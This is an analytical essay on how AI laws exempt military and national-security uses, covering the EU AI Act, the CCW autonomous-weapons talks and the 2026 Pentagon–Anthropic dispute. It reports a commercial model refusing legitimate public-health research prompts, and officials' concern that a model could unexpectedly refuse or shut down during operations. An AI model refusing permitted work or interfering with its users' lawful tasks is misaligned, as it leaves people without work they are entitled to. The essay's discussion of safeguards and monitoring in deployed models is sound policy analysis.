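Aljosa Ajanovic, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, argues that checking a military system when it enters civilian markets is too late. By then, he told Besliu, regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed in doing so. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX adds that the training data may not meet civilian standards, for example because it is classified or reflects the conditions of one military operation.

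Civilian companies also complete their conformity assessments when development is nearly over, so timing alone does not explain the problem. But they know from the start that they will have to describe where their training data came from, how they selected and labeled it, and what gaps remain. A company that expects to sell only to an army has no such reason to keep these records, and a defense ministry may classify any that exist.

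A regulator could still refuse a system whose maker cannot produce the records, as the US Navy does with submarine parts. The AI Act makes such a refusal less likely because, for most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Incomplete records might go unnoticed until something went wrong. The critics are therefore right to worry, though their complaint applies as much to the Act's method of assessment as to the military exclusion.

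Gambula disputes that military AI develops without rules. He told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defense systems, since an army will not buy equipment that fails them. Armed forces do impose demanding checks on aircraft, but these checks mostly concern whether equipment works and whom it might injure in military use. They rarely cover whether a company collected photographs lawfully or whether tests included the kinds of people a civilian user will meet.

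Suppose the army requires the camera to find 95 percent of people and tests it on footage in which 98 percent of them are adults. If it finds 96 percent of the adults but only 60 percent of the children, its overall score is 95.3 percent and it passes. In a flooded town, it would miss two in every five children, even though the test was adequate for the army's purpose and Gambula's standards bound the supplier as he describes.

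Slijper also pointed out that military AI changes constantly, so a single check when a system moves from military to civilian use would soon be out of date. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification and requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems in service. It is unclear how well this works for a product whose updates come from a classified program.

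Facial recognition companies are the critics' main example. Slijper named Clearview AI, which reportedly works closely with the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, and Corsight, which works with the Israeli military. Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, has used Corsight's software together with Google Photos to help identify possible targets. Corsight claims its software can recognize a person with less than half of the face visible. An Israeli officer told the New York Times in 2024 that the program had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. A soldier at a checkpoint can hold and question somebody based on such a match. If a city police force bought the same software, its wartime record would be of little use to them without data on these errors.

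Clearview, by contrast, moved from civilian to military use. The company copied billions of photographs from public websites to build its database, sold searches to American police, and in 2022 offered the service free to Ukraine's defense ministry. The objectionable data collection took place in civilian life, so military secrecy did not cause it. European data protection authorities have fined the company for the collection, with the Dutch authority imposing a fine of €30.5 million in 2024.

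The Act still has a gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet. A firm that did this only for a defense ministry would be outside the ban. If the firm later sold police a program to search the finished database, the ban might not cover that program, because it would not itself copy any images. Data protection law might, but assessing the system when it enters civilian use would be too late, because the database would already exist.

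EU defense funding makes such moves from military to civilian use more likely. Besliu describes two projects under the European Defence Fund: FaRADAI (€18 million), which involves the German sensor maker Hensoldt, and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), which the Spanish company Indra leads. Indra markets a platform called IndraMind for both defense operations and civil infrastructure. Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, though it told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use. No EU institution has the authority to track the funded systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund pays for research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula attributes the gap to national sovereignty and suggests that states adopt shared technical standards voluntarily.

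### What counts as national security

The exclusion covers national security as well as defense, and member states have no common definition of national security. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Vogiatzoglou doubts that the national security part of Article 2(3) is consistent with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Vogiatzoglou relies mainly on the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which concerned governments that required telecommunications companies to keep customers' data. The court held that a state could escape EU law on national security grounds only for activities it carried out itself, and that EU law applied when the state imposed duties on private companies in a field EU law covers. Article 2(3) also excludes private firms' activities, "regardless of the type of entity".

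The court also tried to separate national security from public security, the ordinary field of policing. National security concerns serious present or foreseeable threats to the state's essential functions or to society, such as terrorism. Public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Under this test, an army camera that watches for an attack on a parliament after a specific warning would serve national security. The same camera used for routine patrols along a river that migrants cross would probably serve public security or border control, so the Act would apply. A company signing a contract cannot know which of these purposes its product will serve.

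The objection is weaker for the army's own cameras. Telecommunications companies had to keep the data, while a camera maker chooses to sell to an army. The judgment also concerned national security, not military operations. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier, the court held that EU limits on working time can apply to ordinary duties in peacetime but not to military operations. It might also distinguish between an army's activities when it interprets Article 2(3).

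Until such a case arrives, national authorities and the Commission decide how strictly to apply the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou notes that some governments invoked national security broadly when they used Pegasus, a spyware program that infects phones. Companies also influence how the exclusion is used, because security agencies often cannot develop AI without them. A supplier that wants both police and security customers must either make two versions or make one that complies with the law. Vogiatzoglou concludes that systems for national security alone may not be profitable, and that the exclusion may be more a display of state power than something companies use. This seems right for small suppliers but is less convincing for large defense companies, which have long built products for a single government customer.

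Other laws also limit the exclusion. EU data protection rules have a similar exception for national security, but the 2020 ruling narrows it, so the rules can still cover personal data that private companies collected first. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security.

### Civilian rules that reach the military anyway

*Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that armed forces should not count on carve-outs to shield them from civilian law. The boundaries of these carve-outs are "porous" at best, because the same technology serves both markets. Cheverton expects civilian rules to affect the military, whereas EDRi and PAX fear that military products will spread into civilian life.

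She describes three ways this could happen. Rules for civilian products may change what companies offer armed forces, or raise the cost and risk of developing military systems. Courts may also interpret civil laws in ways that affect defense agencies, particularly on liability outside combat.

Limits on police surveillance could shrink the market for a drone camera, so the army would have to pay more of the development cost. A public register of AI systems could omit the army's version of a system but list the commercial model it is built on, which might help an enemy look for weaknesses. Privacy and copyright rules could reduce the data available for training.

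Cheverton offers these possibilities as reasons for defense officials to take part in debates on civilian AI rules. The sponsor of her paper, PrimerAI, sells AI to defense customers, which may explain the paper's emphasis on drawbacks. Cheverton also recognizes benefits and recommends that military technical standards follow civilian ones as far as possible. She gives the example of aviation, where military and civilian AI may have to share airspace.

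The RAF's Belfast freighter, with its civil-standard landing equipment, supports her view of standards. Many AI suppliers also have reason to build to civilian standards because they have far more civilian than military customers. If the camera maker sells to police forces across Europe, the army will probably get a product with documented training data even if it didn't ask for one. A maker that sells only to armies would have no civilian customers to give it a reason to keep those records.

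### Other AI laws and commitments

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defense. Governments may also leave out activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights and democratic processes. Vogiatzoglou finds this exception hard to justify because the organization's own human rights convention has no such general exclusion. The AI convention's explanatory report refers to that treaty and others, which still bind governments that leave out national security.

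South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, excludes AI for national defense or security only if the AI serves those purposes alone and a presidential decree specifies it. The first condition resembles the EU's requirement that exempt systems serve such purposes "exclusively". The second requires the government to publish which kinds of system qualify, whereas in the EU a company or army can simply treat a system as exempt.

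American states have taken another approach. California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, whoever their customers are. The law has no general exemption for military use, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it would strictly conflict with a federal contract. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must therefore still publish a framework, but the framework need not cover the Pentagon's lawful use of the model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that regulate developers.

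Federal guidance bases its exemption on the type of computer system. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for uses with a large effect on people's rights or safety. It does not apply to AI in a "national security system", which by statute includes systems for intelligence work, weapons and the command of forces but not for routine business such as payroll and personnel. The memorandum can therefore cover a Pentagon program that sorts job applications, but not one that sorts targets. It would usually cover the border agency's drone camera too, because the agency is civilian and finding people at a border is not normally a military function.

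On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an industry agreement alongside an executive order on "super intelligence", its name for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the six companies' promises are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these reported promises depends on whether a customer is military. An auditor could examine how a company manages its defense work, but the company could legally withhold classified contracts from the auditor.

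| Instrument | Military use | How the text deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded | Systems only, and only for exclusively military, defense or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded | Defense entirely; national security at each government's choice, with conditions |
| South Korea's AI law | Excluded | Only where a presidential decree specifies the AI |
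| California's SB 53 | Partly excluded | Developers have duties, but lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
| M-25-21, for US agencies | Partly excluded | National security systems are outside, routine defense business is inside |
| White House Accord | Unmentioned | Voluntary promises about how a company runs itself |

Lawmakers can easily exempt the military when they regulate how a product is used, because each use has a purpose. When they regulate the developer of a general-purpose model, the duties apply before anyone knows who will use it. Developer duties in the EU and California therefore cover models that militaries end up using, while the rules on finished systems mostly do not cover military ones. The drone camera's maker may have no duties even though the developer of the camera's model has several. Those duties concern the model in general, so complying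 with them would not show how often the camera fails to detect a child.

### International law as the alternative

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act partly justifies the military exclusion by calling international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, including systems that use lethal force. International humanitarian law requires EU armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. But each state conducts that review itself and need not publish the result, and no international body approves weapons before armies use them.

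Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to prepare elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The members agreed on this wording only provisionally, until they had settled the whole text.

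Progress then seemed to speed up. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half the total, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. A United Nations transcript shows that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced the agreement a day later, before the text was public.

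At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs such weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

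On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it an achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

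The new mandate is still an advance in one respect, because the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and must now draft one. If consensus fails again, states could also take a text from the convention to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In December 2024, 166 states voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against, including Russia. But a treaty adopted by vote would not bind states that declined to join, and those could include the countries that make most of the weapons.

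The case for Recital 24 is stronger than this record suggests. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so lawmakers had little freedom to write product rules for weapons. EU rules also would not bind Russia, whereas the law of war binds every side in a conflict. Common limits on drones that pick their own targets belong in an international agreement, even if states have not managed to write one.

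The argument is much weaker for the rest of what Article 2(3) excludes. A program that ranks applicants for army jobs would be high-risk if a civilian company used it for hiring, and the law of war does not cover how an army recruits. The drone camera is not a weapon unless somebody connects it to one, so the draft's definition would not include it. Even if all 128 states signed a binding treaty in 2028, the camera's maker could still sell it to an army without showing its training data to anyone outside the defense ministry.

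## Commercial AI models in military service

Unlike the Predator, language models reached the public before they reached armed forces. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a rival model from Anthropic, in 2024. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code. With access to other software, it can also act as an autonomous system.

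No civil authority had to approve commercial AI models before the public could use them, so a defense exemption had little to remove. Military use affects the safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily, such as monitoring customers for misuse. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to give up two of its safeguards.

### From public product to classified network

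*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's case, gives the fullest public account of how a commercial model enters military service. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for sensitive but unclassified data in the cloud, and a month later the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national-security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through other companies' platforms, and contractors build Claude into their own products.

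Anthropic has no access to its models after handing them over. Before approving a model for operations, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with reference results.

The public version of a commercial model can be too restrictive for official work, because refusals that are reasonable when a stranger asks about a dangerous disease can also block scientists who study it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

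| Safeguard | Public Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave safely | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| Outside tests before use | No general legal requirement in the US | The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
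| Usage policy | Users agree to it, and monitoring can reveal violations | A contract term that Anthropic can't enforce technically |

Of the safeguards on a commercial model, training carries over best to military use because it is part of the model. Monitoring loses most of its value, since Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks or how the model answers. The company learns of a dangerous mistake by Claude Gov only if somebody in the government reports it.

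A supplier has even less control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then run a copy. The American company Scale AI adapted Meta's open Llama model into Defense Llama, and Chinese researchers with military ties used Llama to build ChatBIT. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists both among systems that developers have demonstrated. Meta's public terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not stop a foreign army from ignoring them.

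### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Suppliers would also have to give the department their newest models within 30 days of public release.

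Hegseth's memorandum lists testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers" to rapid use. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

A good argument for fast approval is that new models appear every few months and often make fewer mistakes than the ones they replace, so a slow process can leave soldiers with the less reliable version. But 30 days is short for finding rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes a particular dangerous error less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without that error, or 1,000 a day for a month. Computers can run that many prompts quickly, but people still have to write realistic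 cases and decide what counts as a correct answer.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy makes oversight a negotiable exception and that "any lawful use" clauses move responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. That shift could work if the government did strong testing of its own, but the Pentagon was cutting its operational test office at the time. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a December 2025 law that requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, including testing procedures and security requirements. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the law, but the Pentagon writes the framework, and Kraus expects that it may apply the law less cautiously than the text suggests.

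The law may permit an officer to rely on a model's advice without setting any standard for how often the model must be right, so a lawful use can still be unreliable. Once a supplier accepts a clause permitting any lawful use, it can no longer stop the Pentagon from using a model for a particular task because it considers the model unready.

### Anthropic's limits and the government's objection

The Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating in the fall of 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Anthropic had already allowed national-security customers to use Claude for some work it prohibited elsewhere, including offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

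Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it found Anthropic's limits on these uses unacceptable.

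On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of defense contracts, or perhaps use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without its usage limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

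The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He said the company had told negotiators in December that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

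Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports much of Trump's agenda, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

Anthropic replied that it could not shut down a model it had already delivered. A delivered model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new one that the Pentagon can test first. The company suggested that the questions about the operation were a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

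The evidence supports Anthropic on sudden shutdowns, and the government largely dropped its claim about them in the California case. The government's concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon will need newer models, the supplier decides how to train them, and no test can rule out every unwanted refusal. But that concern applies to every company that trains models for the Pentagon, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque.

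### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin found that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

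On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motive does not matter. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

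| | California ruling | Washington appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thinks the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand as interpretations of their statutes, but the courts disagree about why the government acted.

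Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deliberate deception because the law also lists sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern is substantial because every developer shapes its model through training, so the majority's definition could fit any of them. But the government would still have to show a national-security risk, and the Pentagon would lose useful suppliers if it used the label often.

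Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the California ruling, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

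### What the other laboratories agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The company still lists three prohibited uses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

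OpenAI relies on technical controls to enforce these limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on computers aboard a drone or missile. The company runs and can update its own safety software, including programs called classifiers that flag particular kinds of use. Amodei reportedly called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was criticizing a rival that had just won the business his company lost. The cloud rule doesn't cover every military use that might worry the public, because a cloud model could still help choose a target for a weapon that carries no model.

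OpenAI appears to retain more control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon therefore seems to object less to a supplier's technical control than to its claim that it may refuse lawful uses. The government could reasonably reply that a company that has agreed to all lawful uses has less reason to interfere. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply-chain label, and some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

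On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already planned to adopt xAI's Grok model in January. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agreements cover "lawful operational use".

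Outsiders know little about what else these companies accepted. Senator Warren's office complained in July, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. OpenAI published some of its terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google or SpaceX obtained similar limits.

By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The switch therefore took about the six months Trump had allowed, which suggests that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing. A European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to protect it, because the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses.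 Mistral, a French developer, has chosen to build defense models with the German company Helsing.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after employees protested. Maven has since grown into a system that uses software from the data company Palantir to combine intelligence from many sources and help officers choose targets. In such a system, a language model can search and summarize reports while other software detects objects in images.

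The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

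Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, under the six-month phase-out. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Public evidence does not establish that Claude or any other model selected the school.

These explanations can overlap. If a database still listed a building as military after it had become a school, a model could summarize the record accurately and still mislead an officer. A reviewer with more time might notice the error, but so might one without AI who checked a recent photograph. Investigators would need records of what the system displayed and who approved the strike. The Senate's draft defense bill would require such records for autonomous weapons, but Maven mainly advises people and might not count as an autonomous weapon.

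### Failures that civilian models carry into weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that military systems inherit the weaknesses of the civilian models and methods behind them. Their main example is brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think unimportant. Developers can make this worse by repeatedly tuning a system until it passes trials in one place. A targeting model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may then fail in the tropics. Officers may not notice the failure because they can't easily see how the model reached its answer.

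The paper proposes stricter oversight for any system that depends on machine learning with such risks and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person. The proposal would probably cover a language model in Maven. Directive 3000.09 would not usually require a senior review of such a model, because the model does not attack targets itself.

The paper makes a stronger case for how failures could happen than for how often they do. It lists many military systems in use, but the list does not show that each has failed in these ways. Many attack drones run small image-recognition programs that have little in common with Claude or ChatGPT. Newer models also handle unfamiliar tasks better than those of early 2025.

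Millions of civilians use a commercial language model before soldiers rely on it, an advantage the K-MAX lacked. They find its faults, and the developer can correct many of them in the next version. But few civilians use the model for military tasks, such as checking whether a building in a satellite image is still a barracks, so faults in those tasks may go unnoticed.

### How a large buyer affects civilian safety

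The Pentagon can reward companies for weaker limits on the use of their models. The clearest evidence is that it excluded Anthropic and bought from companies that accepted lawful use as the standard. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes the company's absence from the May agreements to its safety restrictions. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. The government's power over AI companies therefore comes more from its ability to damage a supplier's other business than from the size of its purchases. The Orange Book never gave the government that kind of influence over computer makers.

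Some companies loosened their public policies on military use before Hegseth wrote his strategy. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. Meta made an exception for American national-security agencies in November 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge it had made after the Maven protests not to build AI for weapons. The prospect of defense contracts probably contributed, and the war in Ukraine and a belief that democracies need military AI may have too. These changes are not evidence that companies weakened protections for ordinary users, which are easier to keep when the government has separate versions.

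One part of Hegseth's strategy could affect the public versions more directly. He rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for "objectivity". The public and military versions share training more closely than any other safeguard, so a developer that wants to pass these benchmarks without paying for a separate model might change how it trains both. This could be good if the benchmarks measure accuracy, or bad if officials use them to penalize caution.

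Military buyers can also pay for better safety. The Pentagon's vetting and its tests of each new model are already more demanding than most business customers could manage. The 2025 defense law requires security standards that address risks from the department's use of AI, and suppliers will have to meet them under the relevant contracts. Civilians could benefit if a developer used the same protections for its public models, because anyone who stole a model could remove many of its safeguards.

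In June, Michael himself said that developers had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could use as weapons (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was referring to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is strong at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos and worked with them on protecting critical software, even while the two sides were in court. Because the company paid for some of that work, it is better evidence of useful cooperation than of the effect of military spending.

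So far, the evidence that military use weakens limits on AI models is more direct than the evidence that it improves testing, because the public can see which company lost its contracts and why. Better testing may be happening without public knowledge, but it helps civilians only if developers learn the results and use them. If the government classifies its new testing methods, as NSPM-11 allows, a hospital may be unable to find out whether the Pentagon found a fault in the model it is considering.
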